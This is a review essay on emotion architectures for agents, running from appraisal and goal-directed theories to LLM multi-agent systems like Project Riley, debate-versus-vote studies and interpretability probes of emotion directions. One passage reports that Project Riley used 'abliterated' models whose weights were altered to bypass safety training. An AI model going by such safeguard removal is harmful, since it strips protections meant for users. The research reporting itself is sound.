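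The psychologist Nico Frijda identified emotion with an action tendency and the experience that goes with it. He held that such a tendency has "control precedence", meaning that it takes priority over the agent's other goals. This is stronger than a vote because the tendency interrupts whatever the agent is doing, much as in Simon's theory. But precedence comes in degrees. In Moors's example, losing the soap in the shower creates a tendency to pick it up, but this is far less emotional than losing a friend. A voting agent would behave similarly if the weight of an emotion's vote grew faster than the emotion's intensity.

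The two-stage view is attractive because appraisal and competition each supply what the other lacks. But Moors objects that evaluating a situation is not enough to pick a good action. She imagines two street fighters, one who thinks she is the stronger and one who has noticed an escape route. Both have some control over the situation, and appraisal theories link high control over a threat to fighting. These theories therefore predict that both fighters first feel an urge to fight, although the one with the escape route would do better to run.

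Many appraisal theorists answer that a later process can override the first urge. A programmer can instead let the fear unit score each action by its likely results, so that an open gate raises the score for fleeing. But a fear unit that predicts which action will keep the agent safe does the same job as a goal of staying safe. The more flexible the emotion units become, the harder it is to tell this design from one with competing goals.

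### The pattern view

Scherer calls the coordinated change that defines an emotion in his theory "synchronisation". Appraisal theorists who take the pattern view, including Scherer, leave out the overall judgement of "danger" and have each appraisal variable affect the response directly. As Moors explains, relevance determines the strength of the action tendency, and the event's fit with the agent's goals determines whether the agent approaches or withdraws. Control determines whether the agent tries to change the situation or adapts to it. These variables can produce indefinitely many patterns. Moors compares emotion words to colour words, which divide up a continuous range but are of little use to a physicist.

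Barrett and Russell also reject emotion modules, and they doubt that the parts of an emotion are closely coordinated. If fear had its own module, frightened people should show a characteristic set of responses, and researchers have not consistently found one. Moors, citing reviews by Barrett and others, judges that the evidence for bodily responses specific to each basic emotion is weak or absent. People smile when proud, embarrassed or in pain as well as when happy. Many of the positive results come from studies in which people match pictures of faces to emotion words, which does not show that an emotion produces the facial expression.

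Defenders of basic emotions read the same literature more favourably. They argue that emotions in the laboratory are often too weak to produce the full response, and that people regulate their emotions or feel several at once.

Weak links between emotions and behaviour are evidence against a rule that fear always causes flight, but not against the existence of fear units. When the agent beside the dog used a weighted sum, fear was its strongest emotion, but it waited because its other emotion units also counted. An observer who recorded only "fear" and "waiting" would find a weak link between fear and flight, even though the program has a permanent fear unit. To show that people have such units, researchers would have to measure them separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

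The pattern view also has a gap, because a pattern can't vote but the agent still has conflicting reasons to act. Merging the food and the dog into one set of appraisals could leave the agent standing still, as averaging did with Kismet. The agent has to appraise them separately, which gives it two action tendencies that it can't follow at once. Soar-Emote avoids this by attending to one stimulus at a time. The pattern view therefore replaces competing emotions with competing tendencies or stimuli, and a designer still needs a rule for choosing between them.

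### The goal view

Moors rejects emotions as a separate cause of behaviour. In her goal-directed theory, an agent compares its situation with a goal. If the two differ, it can act to change the situation, change the goal, or reinterpret the situation. If it acts, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which combines the value of an outcome with the chance of achieving it. The result feeds into the next cycle. Moors argues in *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026) that most behaviour and feelings, emotional or not, come from many such cycles competing with one another.

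On this theory, a heavy drinker who is trying to stay healthy has two competing goals, feeling high and being healthy, rather than one goal opposed by a blind impulse. Someone who ruins a friendship by lashing out may, at that moment, value status more than the friendship. Moors gives a smaller role to responses that a stimulus triggers directly, as when a Belgian driver in Britain drifts to the right-hand side of the road out of habit.

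Some appraisal theorists see this as a shift in emphasis. Stussi, Gaudré and Sander, in *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes in Explaining the Effects of Emotion* (2026), note that both kinds of theory start with an evaluation and give goals a central role. Appraisal theories concentrate on evaluating the event, while Moors's theory concentrates on evaluating the possible responses. Stussi and colleagues use her theory to explain "doomscrolling", the compulsive reading of bad news, as a case where the goal of reducing uncertainty outweighs the goal of feeling good.

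The AI researcher Aaron Sloman reached a related position by thinking about how to design a mind. He proposed an architecture with three layers, for reacting, deliberating and managing one's own thinking. In his account, some emotions arise when goals conflict in a system that lacks the resources to pursue them all. These emotions emerge from the interaction of other processes and have no component of their own. Sloman called a model "shallow" if it represents fear as a number attached to a few rules, a criticism that applies to most programs with emotion units.

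Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, dispute Sloman's view, which they read as claiming that emotion is a by-product with no direct role in controlling thought or behaviour. In their view, a mind needs an emotion mechanism to coordinate its layers, because a designer can't anticipate every conflict between processes and write a response to each. They cite experiments in which changing people's emotional state changed their memory, perception and attention.

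Those experiments are good evidence that emotional states have effects, but weaker evidence against emergence, because an emergent state can have effects too. A traffic jam is only cars interacting, but it delays every driver in it. Alvarado and colleagues don't restore separate fear and anger units either. They expect valence and arousal to matter most, and their proposed system, Joshua Blue, has no active competition among its components.

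Jin (2026), in *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, states the goal view in its simplest form, using the Soar architecture. When Soar cannot select its next action, it opens a subtask, searches for a new action and stores the result as a rule. Jin labels these steps surprise, nervousness and relief. Lowering a target after repeated failure is sadness, and abandoning the goal is grief. On this account, Soar needs a module only to recognise emotions, not to create them. Jin offers no experiment and says the mind makes "complex trade-offs" between goals, but gives no rule for them.

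If emotion words only described the competition afterwards, removing the recognition module would leave the agent's immediate behaviour unchanged. In people, though, labelling an emotion may influence the next decision. Moors describes an experiment by Kristen Lindquist and Barrett in which participants first concentrated on either an angry or a frightened person in a picture. This affected how much risk they took in a later task, which suggests that it changed whether they interpreted their own state as anger or fear.

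Other critics argue that goals can't explain everything. Moors's 2026 reply to them, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists counterexamples that include people whom emotion leaves unable to decide and people whose emotions persist against their better judgement. Someone who fears the dog despite knowing that its chain will hold would have such a "recalcitrant" emotion. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) supports Moors's claim that emotions involve decisions but argues that recalcitrance requires two kinds of emotional mechanism.

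Moors can reply that the person has another, less visible goal, or overestimates the chance of a bite. Either may be true, but researchers can explain any behaviour if they can always add a hidden goal. The reply is therefore convincing only if they measure people's goals and expectations before predicting what they will do.

### The 2026 implementation

Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, turned the theory into a program. Moors was part of the team. The program calculates affect, meaning how positive or negative the agent's state is, from two "affect traces". One comes from detecting a discrepancy and the other from selecting an action:

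discrepancy: D = t − f

expected utility of an action: u = p × v

discrepancy trace: v if D = 0, or −v × D if D > 0

action trace: the highest u among the available actions

total affect = discrepancy trace + action trace

Here t is the target, f is the agent's current position on the same scale, v is the importance of the goal, and p is the agent's estimate of the chance that an action will remove the discrepancy. The theory doesn't specify most of these formulas, so Hilpert and colleagues chose simple ones.

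In their first simulation, the agent wants to throw a six, with a target of 5 and an importance of 1. Its affect is −5 before it can throw. Once it can throw, the one-in-six chance of success raises its affect to about −4.83. A six raises it to +1. In one version every other result leaves affect at −5, while in another a near miss feels better, so a five gives −1 and a one gives −5.

In the second simulation, the agent walks along a corridor towards a goal five steps away. Each step has a 10% chance of dropping it into a trap. Some agents know about the trap and others expect certain success. Some notice their progress along the corridor ("gradual"), and others register only whether they have arrived ("binary"). The formulas give these values for total affect:

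| Version | At the start | One step from the goal | In the trap | At the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, unaware of trap | −4.00 | −4.00 | −5.00 | 2.00 |
| Binary, aware of trap | −4.41 | −4.10 | −5.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradual, unaware of trap | −4.00 | 0.00 | −8.00 | 2.00 |
| Gradual, aware of trap | −4.41 | −0.10 | −8.00 | 2.00 |

An agent that knows about the trap becomes more positive as it gets closer, even if it doesn't register its progress, because its chance of success rises from 59% to 90%. The program has no separate module for hope or anticipation. When the agent falls into the trap, its affect drops because the discrepancy grows (which Hilpert and colleagues call a loss), because its chance of success vanishes (which they call a disappointment), or both. In the binary versions, only disappointment occurs, and it is greatest for the agent that thought it couldn't fail.

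These results follow directly from the formulas, so they show that the theory is precise enough to run, not that it is true of people. Hilpert and colleagues have yet to compare the program with human data. The program also leaves out learning and any carry-over of affect from one moment to the next. Progress affects the total more than hope does, but only because Hilpert and colleagues chose scales that give the discrepancy trace a much larger range than the action trace.

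The biggest omission is competition, since the agent has one goal and at most one useful action in each state and so never has to choose. It also responds only to what has already happened. If its goal were to avoid injury and it stood unhurt in front of the dog, the program would count that goal as achieved and add to its positive affect until the dog bit it. The full theory allows for anticipated events, which are needed to explain fear.

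### Same behaviour, different labels

With a second goal, the goal view can come close to a voting architecture. Suppose that eating is worth 0.6 to the agent and staying unhurt is worth 1.0. If it approaches, it has a 0.7 chance of eating and a 0.6 chance of staying unhurt. If it flees, it will certainly stay unhurt but won't eat. Adding the expected utilities gives 0.42 + 0.60 = 1.02 for approaching and 1.00 for fleeing, so the agent approaches. If it instead acts on the largest expected utility for any single goal, it flees, because fleeing scores 1.00 for staying unhurt and no other score is above 0.60. Hilpert and colleagues define the action trace for one goal only, so their program doesn't specify which rule to use.

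A designer could rename the two goals "enjoyment" and "fear", call their values "intensities" and call the chances "scores". The sum would then be the same weighted sum that an agent with emotion units might use, so both agents would always choose the same action. Watching either agent would not reveal which labels its designer had in mind.

Observers may attribute emotions to animals and babies when their behaviour has a simpler explanation. Ortony, Norman and Revelle (2003), in *Affect and Proto-affect in Effective Functioning*, describe a newt that mates under water but has to come up to breathe. When it can't do both, the more critical drive temporarily inhibits the other. These two drives are enough to explain the newt's dash to the surface, though someone might call it panic. Similarly, people say that a baby who spits out something bitter dislikes it. Ortony and colleagues think the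 baby's most basic level of processing has only assigned a negative value to the taste and triggered a response, and that an emotion of dislike would require further interpretation.

### Evidence that could separate the views

The views do make different predictions if the units differ in more than name:

| Test | Two-stage view | Pattern view | Goal view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong agent sees an escape route | an early urge to fight, which the agent may then override | the same | an urge to flee from the start |
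| An unrelated fright comes just before the dog | leftover fear makes fleeing more likely | depends on how long the pattern lasts | no effect unless the fright changes a goal's value or an expectation |
| Someone disables one part of the agent | without the fear unit, it fears neither the dog nor the storm | no single part produces fear | without the goal of avoiding injury, it still fears for its shelter |
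| Researchers measure all the components together | a few recurring packages | coordinated changes in indefinitely many patterns | changes that depend on the action the agent selects |

Moors, Fini and colleagues designed an experiment around the escape-route case in *The role of stimulus-driven versus goal-directed processes in fight and flight tendencies* (2019). Participants in a computer task faced stimuli that conflicted with their goals. The researchers stimulated the brain magnetically and measured the resulting muscle response, which can reveal a tendency to act before the person moves. In the most informative condition, participants could easily control the stimulus, but fleeing had the highest expected utility. An early tendency to fight would support the appraisal theories, and an early tendency to flee the goal view.

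Even if such an experiment gives a clear result, a critic can say that a computer task doesn't arouse real emotion. Moors suggests raising the stakes to see whether people switch from goal-directed to stimulus-driven responses. The experiment also can't exclude a voting architecture whose emotion units evaluate actions, since that design predicts flight as well.

Mixed feelings are a problem for any theory that reduces affect to one number. Hilpert and colleagues treat affect as a single scale from negative to positive and add the traces together. If an agent achieves one goal worth 1 and misses an equally important one by 1, its total is zero, the same as if it felt nothing. Ortony and colleagues treat positive and negative affect as at least partly independent, so both can be high at once. Emotion units also allow this, as in Velásquez's example of the marathon winner.

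Scherer and Meuleman's survey relied on memory, so it can't show whether people really have mixed feelings. A better test would ask people to rate pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, several times during an event. If both ratings were high at the same moment, the single total would not accurately describe what people feel. The goal view could still be right if it kept a separate trace for each goal, so the finding would not show that people have emotion units.

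Alvarado and colleagues report that animals and humans typically become more aroused when one goal draws them towards something and another drives them away. A rule that simply selects the strongest unit does not explain this, since the agent would flee in the same way whether or not it also wanted to approach. The arousal suggests that the losing tendency stays active or that the conflict itself has an effect, but either competing emotions or competing goals could produce it.

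## Language-model agents that argue and vote as emotions

Cathexis and Kismet represent fear as a number. A designer can instead prompt a language model to respond as if afraid, and have it argue in ordinary sentences with agents prompted to express other emotions. *Project Riley* (Ortigoso, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot with five emotional agents named after the characters in Pixar's film *Inside Out*: Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger and Disgust. The agents discuss the user's message and vote on how to answer it.

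### From message to reply

Project Riley works in four phases. In the input phase, the user can add background information and pictures, which a vision model describes in words. The program then adds the user's message to five separate conversation histories, one for each emotion.

In the second phase, each agent writes an initial answer without seeing the others' answers. In three further rounds, the agents respond to one another's answers, then work out a refined view, and finally return to the original question and write a finished answer.

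In the third phase, the agents vote. Each agent keeps its emotional role but switches to a model built for step-by-step reasoning. It evaluates the candidate answers and votes, with a short justification. In the last phase, a reasoning model without an emotional role turns the result into a reply with an analysis, a passage of Riley's "thoughts" and a final answer for the user.

The agents vote on text, not on bodily actions. Suppose a user writes that a strange dog is lying beside their lunch. Fear might advise leaving the lunch, Anger might advise shouting at the dog, and Joy might suggest throwing a stick for it. The winning advice changes what the user reads, but the system itself has no body to move and no food at risk.

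The reply mainly reflects the winning emotion's answer, or combines several perspectives if there is a tie. Five voters can easily tie, for example by splitting 2–2–1, and all five answers would tie if every agent preferred its own. Combining answers has the same risk as averaging steering commands. It may be reasonable to advise backing away quietly or shouting at the dog, but not both. Even when there is a clear winner, the vote only partly determines the reply, because the synthesising model writes the final text.

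Project Riley follows the rule of one vote per unit, so Fear has one vote whether the user has lost a job or misplaced a recipe. It also has no separate appraisal stage to decide which emotions a message should trigger. All five agents respond to every message, and any appraisal happens implicitly as the language model generates their responses.

### Five prompts, one model

The five emotions share a text model, a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3.6 billion parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters handles the voting and the synthesis. Fear differs from Joy only in its prompts and conversation history. The votes are therefore not independent, because a mistake that the shared model tends to make can appear in every answer.

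Ortigoso and colleagues chose "abliterated" models, with weights altered to bypass safety training. In informal tests, these gave more emotional answers, whereas ordinary models tended to be polite and evasive. The choice complicates any comparison with a standard chatbot, since a difference in tone could come from the altered weights rather than the five emotions.

Ortigoso and colleagues leave open whether separately trained models would behave differently. They suggest training one model for each emotion and comparing the results with those of the shared model.

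### What 17 people thought of the replies

The researchers asked 17 people to try the chatbot on five themes: losing a job, a breakup or lost friendship, a difficult personal decision, anxiety about study or work, and family conflict. They then rated the replies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the lowest and highest average across the themes.

| Question | Lowest average | Highest average |
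|---|---|---|
| Did the reply convey empathy? | 4.12 (breakups) | 4.59 (family) |
| Was it emotionally appropriate? | 4.41 (breakups) | 4.71 (job loss, decisions) |
| Were the answers with the most votes the most appropriate? | 3.94 (breakups) | 4.35 (family) |
| Was it consistent with the question? | 4.41 (breakups) | 4.65 (decisions) |
| Was it useful, or did it help you reflect? | 3.88 (breakups) | 4.29 (decisions, family) |
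| Did seeing the process help you reflect? | 3.76 | 4.24 |
| Did it feel as though a human wrote it? | 3.59 (anxiety) | 3.88 (family) |

Participants also found the replies clear, with the highest average, 4.71, for job loss. Replies about breakups scored lowest on most questions, but the differences are small. The total empathy scores for breakups and family conflict differ by only eight points across 17 people.

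Participants also named the main emotion they saw in each reply, and no emotion got a majority for any theme. For anxiety about study or work, seven chose joy, three sadness and two fear, while the other five each gave a different answer. They may have disagreed because the synthesis blends the emotions, or because reassuring advice doesn't sound like any one of them. Ortigoso and colleagues don't compare these labels with the agents' votes, so the test can't show whether the winning emotion comes through in the final text.

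The largest gap in the evaluation is the lack of a baseline in which the same model writes a reply from one ordinary prompt. The scores therefore show that a small group mostly liked the replies, but not that the emotions, the discussion or the vote improved them. Participants could also see the discussion and the votes, which may have influenced how they judged the replies.

### Armando and the facts that got lost

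Ortigoso and colleagues also built Armando, a version for emergencies. They were responding to the power cut across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when some people asked ChatGPT what was happening and got unreliable information. Armando searches a set of official documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. To save time, it uses an ordinary text model for the voting and synthesis and leaves out Riley's "thoughts".

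The developers retrieve facts just before the synthesis. They first tried retrieving them at the start, so that all five emotions could discuss the same reliable information, but found that the discussion could dilute or distort important details. They give no figures for how often this happened, but the problem is plausible, because each round gives a model another chance to drop an address or change a number.

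In the new order, the emotions vote on answers written without the facts, so they may choose advice that the documents contradict. The synthesising model then has to detect the conflict and correct it.

Ortigoso and colleagues compared Armando's answers with and without retrieval on three questions. When a user asked where the fire was, only the version with retrieval gave the address, a building in Lisbon. When a user who was having trouble breathing asked what to do, both versions gave sensible evacuation advice. The last user wrote "I'm alone" and asked which number to call. The version without retrieval suggested 911 or the local emergency number. The version with retrieval mentioned 112, the correct number in Portugal, but only as an example, and also suggested asking someone nearby. Because both versions included the emotions, these comparisons show the value of retrieval but not what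 the emotions contribute.

### Agents that appraise first

Most other emotional agents built on language models have one emotional state instead of several voters. An early example is the chain-of-emotion architecture for game characters, which Maximilian Croissant and colleagues published in 2024. It first prompts the model to appraise the situation and describe what the character feels. It then adds that description to a second prompt, which the model uses to write the character's next line. If the character met the dog, the model might first write that the character feels threatened and can't get away, and then write a frightened plea for help.

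*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 298 studies, describes the same order, in which the agent appraises its surroundings, infers an emotional state and uses that state to guide its decisions. The survey lists calculating appraisal variables and language models' tendency to misread context among the unsolved problems. A prompt for an appraisal is easier to write than one of EMA's rules, but the appraisal it produces may therefore be wrong.

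Some designs avoid asking the model for an appraisal by calculating the emotion from changes in the agent's situation. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Emotion Alignment Framework for LLM-Empowered Agent in Metaverse Service Ecosystem*, do this for simulated food-delivery riders:

pleasure = k × change in income

arousal = k × change in stamina

dominance = a value set by the rider's place in the income ranking

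Each of seven emotional states has a position on these three scales. Anger and fear are both unpleasant (−0.51 and −0.62) and aroused (0.59 and 0.82), but anger has positive dominance (0.25) and fear negative (−0.43). A rider's rank can therefore determine whether a loss of income leads to anger or fear, much as the ability to cope does in Roseman's theory. The formula for arousal works less well, because if k is positive, arousal is negative whenever a rider is using up stamina, so riders could be angry or afraid only while they recover.

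Ma and colleagues extended this design in *Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (2025). A change of emotion affects behaviour by making the agent reconsider its goals. In their example, a rider who has been pursuing income goes from sadness to surprise. The program then checks the rider's state, finds that its health is poor while its income and rank are fine, and makes health the new priority. The language model receives this goal in its prompt, chooses an action and gives a reason, which the program stores for later decisions.

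They simulated six riders for 30 days and report that their agents behaved more like humans than other types of agent did. This result supports including the emotional step only if the same agents behave less like humans when they set priorities directly from income, health and rank.

*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) stays closer to appraisal theory. In its simulated world, AGIMUD, a blocked goal triggers anger, danger triggers fear and a loss triggers sadness. Each emotion has an action tendency, such as combat for anger and rest for sadness. A separate calculation scores possible actions for personal values, social norms, beliefs about others and fairness, and picks the one with the highest total. That total does not include emotion, so a designer who combines the action tendencies with the scores still has to decide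 what happens when fear promotes fleeing but the highest-scoring action is to share food.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a crowd of agents linked by appraisal. Each agent perceives its neighbours, appraises their behaviour, updates its own state and chooses an outward expression, which its neighbours then appraise. Emotions can spread this way, but the agents are separate individuals and don't vote on a joint action.

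Designs with one agent per emotion seem to be rare. *EmoMAS* (2026), a negotiation system, comes close because it coordinates several specialised agents and uses seven emotional labels, including neutral. But the labels describe the emotional stance of a reply, and an agent can take different stances, so no agent permanently represents one emotion such as fear. Language-model designers have thus tended to implement only one stage of the two-stage view, either appraisal or competition. Project Riley has competition without explicit appraisal, while the agents that appraise first usually have little or no competition between emotions.

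### What discussion adds when the voters share a model

Nobody seems to have tested whether discussion helps emotional agents, but researchers have studied the same procedure without the emotions. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and the final answer is usually decided by majority vote. The obvious comparison is a vote on the initial answers.

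Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, five agents using the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, and five agents that only voted averaged 76.9%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the corresponding averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also used less computing than debate because the agents skipped the discussion.

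They explain this with a simple model of belief. Each agent has a count for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, it adds one for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so that each has a 0.6 chance of being right. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which gives:

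expected new belief = (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.6

If four happen to be right, belief in the correct answer rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5. Debate therefore helps in some cases and hurts in others, but the average stays the same, a process called a martingale. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, where debate did only slightly better than voting on average and many gains and losses cancelled out.

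The argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons. If correct reasoning persuades better than incorrect reasoning, debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. Debate could also help if one agent knows something the others don't. Riley's emotions have little information to share, since they use the same model and all see the same message.

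Agents can also persuade one another of the wrong answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debate always reduced accuracy on a set of common-sense questions, compared with a vote on the initial answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, looked for the cause by giving teams of ten identical agents different things to read before they revised their answers. On difficult arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B produced these results:

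| What the agents read before revising | Team accuracy | Agreement within the team |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own previous answer | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Other agents' reasoning on the same problem | 58.8% | 83.5% |
| Other agents' reasoning on unrelated problems | 63.2% | 71.4% |

Without the other conditions, researchers could easily have credited debate with the whole improvement over a single attempt, which scored 25.6%. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic steps, but the relevant reasoning clearly didn't cause the improvement. Debate mainly made the agents agree. In another model's debates on the same kind of problem, at least one agent had the correct answer 53.0% of the time, but the team chose it only 20.7% of the time. If Riley's emotions reach a consensus after three rounds, they may have copied one another.

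### Do different personas help?

Unlike identical agents, emotional agents have prompts that push them towards different answers. Choi and colleagues tested something similar by giving five agents different professional roles. On mathematics problems, voting scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%. On medical questions, where the roles included a doctor and a psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% and voting 82.4%. Discussion may therefore be more useful when the agents' different perspectives fit the task.

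Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a much larger test with 23 models. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a majority vote over nine independent answers, so both methods generated nine answers. Across four tasks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) as voting, because agents reread one another's answers.

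When Ferreira and colleagues gave the debaters very different personas, the average fell to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas did even more harm, lowering accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on common-sense questions compared with debate without personas, so the drop probably wasn't caused by agents with different styles misunderstanding one another. Playing any role seems to make a small model somewhat less accurate, and variety recovers part of the loss. Stronger models lost less accuracy. Project Riley's text model is small enough for this to be a concern, although the personas in the study were reasoning styles rather than emotions, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

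The study also found that almost all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In a test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat. Riley's later rounds may therefore add computation without improving the answers.

Other comparisons from 2026 had similar results. *PACE* (2026) summarises several, including one by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat debate when both were allowed the same amount of reasoning. Another, by Kim and colleagues, covered 260 arrangements of agents that use tools. The benefit of multiple agents shrank as the underlying model improved, and once baseline performance exceeded roughly 45%, using multiple agents made results worse.

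These studies mostly use questions with a correct answer, so their results may not apply to tasks such as giving advice about a breakup. A discussion that doesn't improve arithmetic might still raise a worry that a single agent would have missed. There is little evidence on open-ended writing. When Choi and colleagues had agents discuss summaries of news articles, the best agent's score barely changed over three rounds, but the score measured overlap with a reference summary, not empathy.

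### The missing controls

Project Riley changes several things at once. It adds emotional roles, discussion, a vote, a synthesis and a lot of computing. Researchers could separate these by comparing the full system with versions that change one part:

| Control | What changes | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | the model considers all five emotions in a single reply | whether separate agents help |
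| Neutral personas | five unemotional roles replace the emotions | whether the emotions matter or any five roles would do |
| Shuffled emotion labels | agents see Fear's answer under Joy's name, and so on | whether votes follow the content or the name |
| Equal computing budget | a plain model gets as many calls and tokens | whether extra computing explains the benefit |
| No discussion | agents vote on their initial answers | whether the three further rounds help |
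| Random winner | the synthesising model receives a false voting result | whether the vote affects the reply |

Riley's five agents each write four answers, which takes 20 calls to the text model. Five votes and a synthesis bring the total to 26, not counting any calls to describe pictures. For a fair comparison, a plain version without emotions could write 20 independent answers, have five neutral judges vote on them and then synthesise a reply. Since Riley's agents also reread one another's answers, researchers should match the total number of tokens as well as the number of calls.

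All versions would have to use the same abliterated models. Participants should see the replies side by side in random order, without the emotional discussion, and say which they prefer. For Armando, researchers should also count the correct facts in each reply, because a calming reply with the wrong address would be dangerous.

A further version could add the appraisal that Project Riley lacks. Before the vote, the model would rate the user's situation for threat, loss and blame, and the program would use the ratings to weight the votes of Fear, Sadness and Anger. Researchers could compare these weights with equal votes and with the same weights assigned at random. If the appraised weights produced better replies than both, that would be evidence that appraisal and voting work better together than voting does alone.

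## Emotion representations inside a single language model

Project Riley implements fear as a prompt and holds the vote among separate calls to a model. A single language model could also contain something like fear in the numbers it computes while processing text, even when no one has asked it to play a frightened character. Researchers can measure and change those numbers, so they don't have to infer a functional emotion from the model's replies alone.

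### Finding a direction for fear

A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Many researchers assume that a concept such as fear corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that the more the concept applies, the further the activation lies along that direction.

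The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation for stories about all emotions from the average for stories about fear. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 2) for all emotions and (5, 2) for fear. The fear direction is then (2, 0), so only the first number matters. A passage about a growling dog with an activation of (6, 7) lies 3 above the all-emotion average in the fear direction, and a passage about a sleeping dog with an activation of (2, 7) lies 1 below it.

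Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it not to name the emotion, so that the direction would capture more than a word. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed from the resulting directions the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these patterns presumably had nothing to do with emotion.

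Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) built emotion directions for the model Gemma2-9B from such features.

Finding a direction proves little by itself, because two sets of texts will almost always differ on average. If the stories about fear take place at night more often than the others, the direction will partly represent darkness.

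### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple formula that estimates from an activation how strongly a concept applies. To test whether a probe responds to meaning, Sofroniew and colleagues took a prompt in which a user reports taking a painkiller and changed only the dose, from safe to life-threatening. The "afraid" reading rose with the dose and the "calm" reading fell, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers.

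A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) found that a small neural network could read emotions from early layers considerably better than a linear probe could.

Steering adds the direction to the model's activations as it runs, to test whether the direction plays a causal role. In the small example, adding 2 to the first number moves the sleeping dog from (2, 7) to (4, 7), which the probe would classify as mild fear. If the model's output changes accordingly, the direction can influence behaviour. But the model may never produce such activations on its own, and adding too much can make its output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language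 Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which way the model had been steered agreed that its tone had shifted as intended between joy and anger. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity.

Removing a direction from a model's activations shows whether the model depends on it. Any removal does some damage, so researchers have to compare the effect with that of removing an arbitrary direction. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each removal of a seven-dimensional emotion space with removals of 50 random spaces of the same size, matched for the overall change in activations.

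Steering with an emotion direction should also not change unrelated judgements. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering with emotion directions changed the emotion a model identified in 47% of images on average, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%.

### Appraisal variables

Tak and colleagues, including Jonathan Gratch, who had built EMA with Marsella, also looked for appraisals inside language models. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events. The people who wrote the descriptions had chosen the emotion they felt from a list of 13 and rated how they appraised the event. For example, the writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" chose pride, and rated the event 5 out of 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other people's responsibility.

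Ten models with 1 to 14 billion parameters picked the writer's own emotion label in roughly 40% of cases or more, compared with about 50% for human readers and 7% for random guessing. Tak and colleagues then analysed only the descriptions that a model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model, so their results may not explain the models' mistakes.

In all ten models, probes could read the emotion well by the middle layers and improved little after that. The researchers then copied activations from a description of one emotion into the model as it processed a description of another. The model's answer switched most often when they copied the output of the middle layers' attention units, which gather information from earlier tokens. When the task was to name the first word of the description instead, the last layers mattered most, so the middle layers don't play the same role in every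 task with this format.

They steered with appraisals only in Llama 3.2 1B. For each appraisal, they found the direction *v* that best predicted the writers' ratings, then subtracted whatever it shared with the other appraisals' directions. They added the remainder, *z*, to the activation *x* at layer 9, with β setting the strength:

x ← x + β × z ÷ (length of z)

Making events more pleasant in this way led the model to infer joy and pride more often, and making them less pleasant led to more sadness, guilt and anger. Raising other people's responsibility increased anger, and lowering it increased guilt. These changes match appraisal theory. The same intervention gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones.

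Changing an appraisal can change the emotion that a model attributes to the writer, at least in one small model. The experiment doesn't test whether the model itself responds emotionally. It also doesn't show that the model appraises first and then infers the emotion, as in the two-stage view. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may merely correlate with emotions in the model, or result from them.

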